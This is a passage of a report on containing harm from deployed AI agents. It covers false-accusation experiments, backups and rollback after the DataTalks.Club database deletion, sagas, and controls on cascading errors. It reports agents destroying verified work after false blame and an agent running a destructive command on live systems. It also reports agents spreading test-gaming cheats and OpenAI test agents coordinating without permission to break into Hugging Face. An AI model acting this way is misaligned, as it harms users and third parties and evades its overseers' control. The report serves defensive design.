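All 14 models in the main comparison ran in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. The choice of model matters more here than in the ROGUE-AI experiments.

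Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then acted on it. Stronger models often found and cited the evidence that the work was correct, but damaged it anyway. This happened in more than half of Claude Opus 5's harmful runs. Agents were less likely to use evidence to resist an accusation when they had just verified the work than when they had inherited it. Accusations did the most damage when they came from someone in authority or appeared in the project's own files, where the agent could take them for part of the job.

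The researchers then tried three interventions on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four different agent products:

1. An **evidence rule**, written into the session, told the agent not to delete or reverse verified work without new evidence that someone could check independently.
2. An **irreversible-action gate** in the surrounding software held back such calls until the agent cited that kind of evidence or the user confirmed a second time.
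3. A **live-signal gate** did the same, but only when the recent transcript suggested that the agent was accepting false blame or overlooking evidence.

Another model gave each run two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for acceptance of blame and one for failure to use the evidence. A program measured harm by replaying a fixed set of later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, and counting how many failed. All measures below run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

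| Measure | What it means | No intervention | Evidence rule | Irreversible-action gate | Live-signal gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False confession severity | Average score for accepting blame | 37.6 | 16.3 | 21.6 | 17.1 |
| False confession rate | Share of runs scoring at least 0.5 for accepting blame | 39.4 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 18.5 |
| Evidence-recognition failure | Average score for failing to use the evidence | 23.9 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
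| Realised over-correction harm | Average share of later events that failed | 34.4 | 11.4 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Over-correction rate | Share of runs in which at least one later event failed | 41.9 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| Caving despite counterevidence | Average harm, weighted by how fully the agent had used the evidence | 16.7 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| CAVE score | Average of confession severity, evidence-recognition failure and harm | 32.0 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 12.8 |

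The irreversible-action gate cut the over-correction rate by about 72%, the live-signal gate by about 74%, and the evidence rule, which is only a text instruction, by about 69%. A well-aimed instruction can therefore work nearly as well as a gate while it remains in the agent's context. This may be partly because the gates also depend on the model, since they open when the agent cites suitable evidence.

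Every accusation in the study was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have done no harm in any run. Mao and colleagues did not measure how many necessary repairs the interventions would prevent. At the kitchen shop, some customers who complain about a wrong address will be right. The agent needs a way to find out which ones, such as checking the courier's record, and an employee to pass the case to when it can't tell.

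### What developers tell their models

Developers' published guidelines for model behavior differ in what they ask of an agent that might cause harm. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) notes that the impact of errors "can be reduced by controlling side effects", expressing uncertainty and "staying within bounds". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that when instructions leave gaps, an agent is "expected to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

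That advice is in some tension with *Designing for Doubt*, which treats filling in a missing field as making a decision on the user's behalf. The two are compatible if the agent fills in only what someone can easily change later. For example, it can choose the title of a draft report, but it should ask which employee named Sarah gets a bonus.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts more weight on human control. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that a model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules. This last requirement comes closest to informed abstention and would apply directly to an agent that looks for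 a stronger password after its own login fails. The other two would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder if it did so openly and halted when told to.

Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft. It plans to publish a revised version in late 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

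A published rule is evidence of what a developer intends, but the model may behave differently. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, nine months after that version of the Model Spec, and the model still damaged correct work in nearly half of the false-accusation runs.

### How far to rely on trained caution

Training can make harmful actions rarer, but it does not limit the damage each one does. Even the most careful model in the false-accusation study damaged correct work in one run in eight. That study concentrates on difficult situations, so an agent doing routine work should fail much less often. The damage from a failure depends on the agent's permissions, so a deployer cannot tell from failure rates whether the next one will waste $40 or destroy the whole customer table.

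The shop can write down what the refund agent should do in each doubtful case and what protects people if the agent does something else. The software should supply these instructions at the start of every conversation and again after any compaction.

| Situation | What the agent should do | What limits the harm if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Two customers have the same name | Ask for the order number and match it to the email address on the account | The agent can open only one customer's records at a time |
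| A refund request times out | Look up the payment once, then pass the case to staff if its status is unclear | The refund service never returns more than the customer paid |
| A customer blames an earlier address change for a lost parcel | Leave the address alone and check the courier's record | The agent can edit each field only once a day |
| Someone asks it to delete old customer records | Decline, and tell staff about the request | Its database login cannot delete anything |
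| The returns policy does not cover the case | Tell the customer so, and ask an employee | Only the classifier that checks outgoing replies |

The shop depends most on the agent's own caution when the agent answers questions about the returns policy. The agent can invent a rule without breaking a spending cap or needing special permission, and a classifier that hasn't seen the policy may not flag a polite, confident email that states the rule. The shop can reduce the risk by giving the classifier the policy and having the agent quote the clause it relies on. If the agent can't find a clause, it should send the question to an employee instead of answering.

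## Keeping actions recoverable

Some mistakes will get past the kitchen shop's limits, its checks and the agent's own caution. The harm they do depends on what the shop had backed up and where it stored the copy.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard scores. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), he describes how Claude Code deleted the platform while he was moving a different website to AWS.

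Both sites used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description and keeps a state file listing what it has built. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate, but sharing one set-up saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. On the evening of 26 February 2026, the state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.

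Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then said it would run "terraform destroy", because removing the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner than deleting them individually. Grigorev had not noticed the swapped file, and the plan sounded logical, so he let the agent go ahead. At about 11 p.m. the command removed the database, the network and the servers.

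The command also deleted the snapshots, copies of the database that AWS had been taking every night at 2 a.m. Around midnight, Grigorev contacted AWS and upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. Support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account and used it to restore the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion.

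Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. The mistake would have done much less damage if the snapshots had survived. PocketOS also recovered its data from a copy that only its provider could reach. Neither company had planned for this kind of recovery, and other customers cannot count on it.

Grigorev blames himself for trusting backups he had never fully tested. He now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, has turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and runs every destructive command himself. Each night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a query to check that it works.

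### What to save and where

| Measure | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Copies everything at one moment, on a schedule or before a risky action | It lacks later changes, or the same command deletes it |
| Version history | Keeps the old value after each edit | An agent with broad access deletes the history |
| Delayed deletion | Hides an item at once; a separate program removes it days later | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
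| Held draft | Keeps an outgoing message in a queue for a few minutes | Nobody looks at the queue |
| Staged commit | Prepares all of a task's changes and releases them together after a check | The check passes a wrong result |
| Separate backup | Stores a copy under an account that the agent cannot use | The copy is too old, or nobody knows how to restore it |

A nightly snapshot can be almost a day old when an agent makes a mistake. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) therefore proposes software that saves the current state before each destructive action. These saved states supplement but don't replace scheduled snapshots, because the software saves only before actions it classifies as destructive.

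A separate backup needs its own login, and no command that deletes the original should also delete the copy. On AWS, staff can copy an automated snapshot to a manual one, which remains after the database is deleted. A guide from the UK's Ministry of Justice explains how to do this and tells staff to check that a snapshot belongs to the right database before using it. Restoring the wrong one also copies over the other database's credentials and encryption key.

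Backups have to be kept for longer than it takes people to notice a mistake. If a customer reports a wrong address three weeks after it was entered, backups that go back seven days contain only the wrong address.

Keeping copies has drawbacks besides using storage. Moving "old_runs" to a recycle bin on the same full disk frees no space, so the agent might go on to empty the bin. Old versions also keep personal data that a customer may have asked the shop to erase.

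### Transactions and sagas

Databases have long used transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a shop's software moves $5 of store credit between two accounts and crashes after subtracting it from one, the database puts the $5 back. Once the software commits the transaction, the changes are final.

An ordinary transaction cannot cover the shop, a courier and a payment company, because each runs its own system. The saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987, handles such cases by splitting the job into steps that take effect immediately and pairing each with a compensating action. For instance, a customer might exchange a pan for a more expensive one:

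| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the new pan in the warehouse | Release the pan |
| 2 | Charge the $30 difference | Refund $30 |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the booking |
| 4 | Email the delivery date | None |

If step $j$ fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order:

$$C_{j-1},\;C_{j-2},\;\dots,\;C_1$$

If the courier booking fails, the software refunds the $30 and then releases the pan. Releasing the pan first could let someone else buy it while this customer was still paying for it. The email comes last because nothing can fully compensate for it.

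Undoing a saga leaves traces that rolling back a transaction would not. The customer sees a charge and a refund, and other shoppers may briefly see the pan as out of stock. The software also needs a record of completed steps that survives a crash, so that it can determine which steps to compensate. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this durability essential to making sagas correct. In their tests on an e-commerce workload, running the whole job as one transaction worked better when few jobs competed for the same data, while sagas worked better when many competed or some steps were slow.

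Sagas also depend on something reporting a failure. If the agent exchanges the wrong customer's pan, every step succeeds and no compensation runs.

*Atomix* combines compensation with staged commits. When an agent books a trip, the software makes the reservations immediately but holds the confirmation email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If a later step fails, the software cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email. In a test of 30 retail tasks where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, *Atomix* finished 57% of the tasks cleanly, while most alternatives, including sagas alone, finished 0% to 7%. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the work did about as well, at 53%, but that method cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

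*Cordon* (2026) likewise holds external effects until it has validated the whole task, and does not treat them as recoverable after releasing them.

### SagaLLM and STRATUS

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. Software outside the models keeps a permanent log of completed actions, the compensating action for each, and a map of which steps depend on which. If a flight booking fails, the system uses the map to find and cancel the hotel and train bookings that depended on it. Separate agents with short contexts check proposed steps against the task's constraints.

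Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four models working alone on four scheduling problems. In one, a driver is collecting wedding guests from an airport when an accident triples travel times at 1 p.m. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had the driver leave for the airport just after 1 p.m., although the driver had already arrived at 12:40. A permanent log prevents a planner from changing past events in this way. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, though they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. They give no success rates, and the problems involved schedules, so the comparison does not show how well compensation works on real bookings.

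Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation method in their customer-service simulations. Compared with no safeguard, it raised average task scores for four of six models on airline tasks but lowered them for five of six on retail tasks.

STRATUS has stronger evidence. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems without human help. Before each attempted repair, the software records the state of the system. An agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the software measures the severity of the remaining fault:

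$$\mu(s)=w_1|A|+w_2|V|+w_3|L|$$

Here $s$ is the state of the system, $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ is the number of broken service guarantees, $|L|$ is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w$ set their relative importance. The software keeps the repair if the system is still running and the severity $\mu$ is no higher than before. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest. In one example, a faulty update raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

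This works only if every change can be undone. The software therefore rejects destructive commands that it cannot reverse, or converts them into reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Only one agent can change the system at a time.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab test suite, compared with 6 for the next-best agent. It solved only 2 without retries, and 3 when each retry started from the state the last attempt left behind. Undoing failed repairs therefore made retrying far more useful, although 13 problems is a small sample. STRATUS also took about four times as long and cost about four times as much as the next-best agent.

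On a second suite, ITBench, STRATUS solved 50% of 18 problems, compared with 9.2% for the suite's own agent. This result is less impressive than it looks, because restarting the failing components was enough in eight of the problems. The simulated faults did not survive a restart, whereas real configuration errors often do.

Chen and colleagues prove that the severity visible between repairs never exceeds its starting level, but the proof assumes that repairs can be undone exactly. They concede that this is hard to achieve for an application's own data and for effects outside the system. The rule also depends only on what $\mu$ measures. A repair that silently deleted one customer's record might raise no alert, and the software would then keep the repair.

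### Restoring without erasing later work

Suppose an agent at the laboratory wrongly changes the first paragraph of a shared protocol at 10 a.m., and a colleague corrects the third paragraph at 11. If someone restores the 9 a.m. copy at noon, they undo both the agent's mistake and the colleague's correction.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a file, each on four text files in four situations, for a total of 48 observations. All four files gave the same results.

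| Situation | Restore the whole old copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restored the file | Restored the file | Restored the file |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file for a person | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| Later edit to the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file for a person | Left the file for a person |
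| Saving the old copy failed | Withheld the agent's edit | Withheld the agent's edit | Withheld the agent's edit |

A three-way merge can undo an agent's edit to a file while keeping changes others have made since. It compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. Differences between the first two versions are the agent's changes, and differences between the last two are everyone else's. If both sets of changes affect the same line, a person has to choose what to keep.

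The other 32 observations covered 16 situations in Git and SQLite, a small database system, with two versions of the text in each. In one Git situation, a contributor saved a new version after the agent had saved a mistaken one. The undo command removed the contributor's version from the history because it was the most recent, and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file survived on disk. Checking that the agent's version was still the latest before running the command prevented this error.

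An agent created a table in a SQLite database, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action restored the database to its exact original state, but also erased the new row. A test that checked only whether the original state had returned would have counted this as a success. A recovery test therefore also needs to include legitimate later work and check that it survives.

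Records in a database can use a conditional restore. If the refund agent has changed customer 812's telephone number by mistake, the repair command might be:

`UPDATE customers SET phone = 'old number' WHERE id = 812 AND phone = 'number the agent wrote'`

The last condition prevents the command from overwriting a newer number. In the SQLite trials, these commands restored the right record when someone had since edited a different one, and changed nothing when someone had since edited that record. An ordinary rollback did not help because the tool committed each update before replying to the agent.

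Waghmare and Sufi chose these situations to expose particular problems, so the results do not show how often recovery fails in practice. They also made the later edits before starting each restoration. Someone who edits a file during the restoration could still lose work.

### When a restored agent repeats a payment

Many agent products let users rewind an agent to a checkpoint, a saved point in its work, and try again. This restores the agent's state but does not reverse a bank transfer the agent has already made.

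*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then crashes while confirming the receipt. The software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of paying and pays again. Banks normally catch such repeats because a conventional program resends the request with the same reference number. A language model writes the request from scratch and may generate a new reference number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob gets $1,000.

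A test of this used Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 sessions with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one. Bob could cause the crash deliberately if he controlled the receipt service.

Rewinding an agent can also let someone reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. A dishonest employee could rewind the agent to the moment after the approval and have it delete another customer's data instead. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but never when the server kept a list of used approvals.

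None of the 12 agent frameworks that Zheng and colleagues surveyed guarantees that each tool call takes effect exactly once. They propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restoration, a second model compares each new call with the log. If the call repeats an earlier payment, the software returns the old receipt without paying again. If the recipient has changed, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues have not built this system, and they note that the second model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tests how five frameworks resume interrupted work and provides a fix.

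More simply, the kitchen shop's refund service can create the reference from the order and return numbers, so the agent never chooses it. A repeated request then carries the same reference, and the payment company can recognise it as a repeat.

### What restoration cannot repair

Recovery tools mostly restore data, but much of the harm happens to people who have already acted on that data. Correcting an address does not bring back a parcel that has gone to a stranger, and deleting a sent email does not undo a disclosure. A customer who receives $4,000 instead of $40 may have spent the money before the shop asks for it back, and reclaiming it could leave them unable to pay a bill. Physical effects are similar, since restarting a freezer does not save food that has thawed.

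Even an exact restoration does not undo harm that occurred before it. DataTalks.Club recovered its data, but students taking a course could not use the platform for about a day. STRATUS's severity rule also leaves out this kind of harm, because it is applied only at the end of a repair. In one successful example, severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, and anyone using the service during the repair experiences the worse fault.

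*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that few systems can roll back the consequences of a bad record, and even fewer can undo external effects such as payments. An undo button can hide these limits from the user. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design that shows the user a preview of what a rollback will restore and marks every effect that the software cannot compensate for automatically.

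### A recovery drill for the refund agent

Before an incident, the shop needs to set limits on how long restoration may take and how much recent data it can lose. A suitable time limit depends on when an incident would start to harm people. If couriers collect parcels at 4 p.m., for example, correcting addresses at 5 p.m. is too late for that day's orders.

Engineers should run the drill on an isolated copy of the shop's systems, with the agent and all outgoing email and payments disconnected. The copy contains real customers' details, so it needs the same protection as the live database. A reasonable set of tests might be:

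| What to damage | Longest restoration time | Most recent data lost | Who must be able to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One telephone number, followed by a genuine edit to the same customer's address | 10 minutes | None | Any customer-service employee on duty |
| 300 delivery addresses, 5 of which customers then correct | 1 hour | None | The manager on duty and an engineer |
| The whole customer table | 2 hours | 15 minutes | Either of two engineers |
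| The whole database, its snapshots and the main cloud account | 8 hours | 24 hours | Two named people whose logins do not depend on that account |

The shop cannot pass all these tests with its present set-up. It has to add a version history to customer records before it can reverse single edits reliably. To meet the 15-minute limit, it also has to copy the database's change log to a separate account at least every 15 minutes. The limit in the last row is 24 hours because it covers a disaster in which only the nightly off-site copy survives.

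A row count, like the query in Grigorev's nightly test, would not detect 300 wrong addresses. The engineers should also compare some records with known correct values and check that the five genuine corrections survived. To measure how much recent data is missing, they can keep a record for an invented customer in the database and have a program write the current time into it every minute. After a restoration, the time in that record shows how recent the restored data is.

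Before reconnecting the agent after a real restoration, staff have to compare the shop's refund records with the payment company's. If the shop restores last night's database at 3 p.m., its records will lack that day's refunds. A customer who asks again could then receive a second refund, just as Bob did.

The shop can automate a nightly restoration, as Grigorev does, and run the full drill every three months. Someone who did not write the instructions should run the drill, at least once while the usual engineer is away. If a test misses its limit, the shop should require approval for the actions that test covers until a repeat test succeeds.

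## Containing errors that spread

A recovery drill prepares the shop for damage of a known size, but some errors keep growing until something stops them. In a cascade, one error causes further errors in later steps, other agents or connected systems.

### Across steps

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has a probability $p$ of a harmful error, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in $n$ steps is

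$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that a 500-step task causes harm is $1-0.999^{500}\approx0.39$, or about two tasks in five. Cutting that risk to 1% would require lowering the chance per step to about 1 in 50,000.

Errors are only approximately independent, because one misunderstanding can spoil many steps. Suppose the error rate still averages 0.1% per step, but all the errors fall in the one task in 100 that contains a hazard, where a tenth of the steps go wrong. The chance that a 500-step task contains any harmful error is then about 1%, compared with 39% if errors were independent, but an affected task contains about 50 of them. Both cases average half an error per task, so a deployer who knows only the average cannot tell whether errors are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few.

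Errors can also cause one another. At DataTalks.Club, an outdated state file turned a later clean-up command into the deletion of the live platform. If each error leads to $R$ further errors on average, and $R$ is below 1, one initial error eventually produces this many in total:

$$1+R+R^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

The total is 2 when $R$ is 0.5 and 10 when $R$ is 0.9. When $R$ is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and a cascade may grow until there is nothing left to damage. $R$ falls as agents catch more of the mistakes they receive and build on fewer of them.

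In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in their input, then used the results to predict how far errors would spread through a group. Across three models and six ways of organising the agents, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. A deployer could therefore look for the agent most vulnerable to errors by giving each one wrong input before connecting them. The tests used knowledge and reasoning questions, so they don't show how errors spread when agents take actions.

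### Across agents that share their work

Agents that read one another's work can also copy one another's rule-breaking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agent's instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not do the task. An honest agent either reported the faulty test or submitted correct code that failed it. A cheating agent might add a special case to return the test's wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

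The figures below come from several experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line reversing the acceptance after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
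| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it. Rejected work should probably be removed from whatever other agents read, although Vaid did not test this.

In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but not that sentence. Refund agents could draw a similar conclusion if their instructions treated every payment that goes through as correct.

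Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Over three further rounds, cheating rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. Copying may not explain the whole gap, since in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

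These rates do not predict how ordinary teams would behave, because an honest agent could never pass and most experiments began with a planted cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating also did not persist in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

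### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests began working together without permission and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

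According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the coordination began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on a shared internal service asking whether other agents had a file it needed. Others found such notes and added their own. OpenAI wiped this board of notes when it rebuilt the service in early July, but the people leading that response did not understand the board's significance. On 8 July an agent stuck on its task started another board by asking for help, and more than 50 agents joined within hours.

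As in Vaid's experiments, many agents had no honest way to succeed. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents also treated one another's messages like instructions. One agent paused because an action seemed unauthorised, then continued when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to join the attack, but over 90% of the 533 active on the board at the time took part.

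According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. When Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, the company was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

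The agents ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its public products. In later tests, the company found that those protections could make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer. The counts are also approximate, because the outside investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. They describe those agents as often unreliable.

### Across connected systems

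An error can enter another system through a person who trusts an agent's output. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a single week. Amazon says that only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times reported a broader problem after seeing an internal document that had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents until someone deleted the reference.

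Accounts of the 13-hour Kiro outage in December 2025 also conflict. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times version, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. In that version, Kiro had the engineer's permissions, and nobody else had to approve its decision to delete and recreate a live environment. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool.

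Amazon blames the outage on misconfigured access, which it calls user error that could have occurred with any tool. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one region, and that no customers asked about it. It calls the claim of a second outage affecting AWS "entirely false". Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems. The separation between AWS's regions probably helped limit the damage.

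A much larger precedent is the failure of automated trading at the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes it in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). A technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched that function on. The old function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept buying and selling.

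In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and ultimately lost over $460 million. The trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so other investors paid or received the wrong price. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trading continued, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This activated the old function there too and increased the losses.

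### Measures and their triggers

| Measure | What it does | What triggers it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Suspends a type of action automatically | Volume, losses or errors pass a preset limit | Damage that builds up slowly below the limit |
| Staged rollout | Gives a change to a few agents before the rest | Any change to the model, instructions, tools or shared data | Faults that the first few agents never encounter |
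| Shared limit | Makes all agents draw on one allowance | The agents use up the allowance | Wrong actions within the allowance |
| Separate credentials and channels | Gives each agent its own login and no place to leave messages for others | Always on; staff revoke one login if its agent misbehaves | Shared services that nobody recognised as a channel |
| Independent check at a handoff | Compares one agent's output with the original record before another agent uses it | Every handoff that leads to a consequential action | Errors in the original record |
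| Fleet-wide stop | Blocks all agents at once | Serious harm, a fault in several agents or an unanswered alarm | Harm already done; agents missing from the inventory |

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how a circuit breaker paused trading in one stock-index futures contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the selling program at the centre of the crash ran for several more minutes after the pause, which illustrates why a breaker belongs in the shared service.

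A breaker also has to be connected to the actions it should stop. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but no software blocked orders when the account exceeded it. Knight's monitoring screen did not display account limits, so staff had to remember them.

Knight had installed its new software in stages, starting five days earlier, but this did not reveal the fault because the trading programme that used the software only opened on 1 August. A staged rollout therefore has to include the situations that the change affects. It also needs a check that every machine has the intended version. The SEC concluded that such a check could have prevented the losses.

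OpenAI's agents built their first message board with a login they all shared. Separate logins let staff identify and disconnect one agent, but agents can still communicate if several of them can write to a place that the others read. Refund agents can instead share a policy file that only employees can edit. An agent that finds a useful shortcut should propose it to an employee instead of posting it for the other agents.

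A check at a handoff should use the original record, because a second agent that reads only the first agent's summary will repeat any mistakes in it. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking an adequate control of this sort, such as comparing the orders leaving its system with those that had entered. Automated checks can also blame the wrong agent. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a scoring program that counted an agent's report of another agent's mistake as the reporting agent's own mistake. A deployer who suspended agents based on such scores would lose the ones that report errors.

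Stopping every agent takes preparation. A monitoring alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the tests did not need to stop. The company halted them after another alert on 19 July. By 23 July it had reports that all work with that family of models had ended, but on 29 July it found one more version running. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

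### Thresholds for 50 refund agents

Suppose a company runs refund agents for 50 shops like the kitchen shop, with one agent for each. On an ordinary day, the agents issue 1,250 refunds totaling $50,000, including 120 totaling $4,800 in the busiest hour. Each agent is limited to $100 per refund, 10 refunds an hour and $2,000 between staff reviews. If a faulty update reached all 50 agents, they could pay out $100,000 in two hours without any of them exceeding its limits.

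The company could start with these thresholds and adjust them as it learns what is normal:

| Situation | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One agent misbehaves | The refund service rejects 3 of its requests in 10 minutes | Suspend that agent's refunds and pass its cases to staff |
| Several agents fail together | 3 agents suspended within an hour | Stop all 50 |
| Payments rise suddenly | 200 refunds or $8,000 in any hour, across all agents | Stop all 50 |
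| Payments rise slowly | $65,000 in a day, across all agents | Stop all 50 until staff have checked a sample |
| The pattern of refunds changes | One reason for refunds reaches twice its usual share | Alert an employee; stop all 50 if nobody clears the alert in 15 minutes |
| The company changes the agents | 1 agent for 2 days, then 5 agents for 4 days, then all 50 | Halt the rollout after any wrong payment that the change caused |

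The three-agent rule catches faults with a common cause. If each agent triggered its own breaker by chance once in 100 days, three would trigger theirs within the same hour only about once in 25 years. A shared fault is a much more likely explanation than chance, even allowing for busy days that affect many shops.

The five-agent stage of the rollout covers about 500 refunds. Even if none of them is wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, which would mean seven or eight wrong refunds a day across all 50 shops. The hourly and daily limits therefore have to stay in place after the rollout ends.

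Any employee on duty should be able to stop all the agents with one control. The refund service should then reject every agent's login within ten seconds, because a message asking the agents to stop might not work, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. The mail server also has to hold the agents' emails, or the agents will keep promising refunds they cannot pay. The service should let payments already in progress finish and record which ones did.

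Given what happened at Knight, staff should not change any software until refunds have stopped. They can then restart one agent, then five, and finally all 50, with two people approving each stage. The company should rehearse the stop every month and compare the agents that stopped with the logins it has issued, so that it finds any forgotten agent before an emergency.

A false alarm does these shops little harm because an hour's stop delays only about 50 refunds on average, so the company can set its thresholds low. Stopping agents that answer emergency calls could injure people, so the deployer would need staff ready to take over before it could safely use an automatic stop.

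## Testing the agent and deciding whether it may act without review

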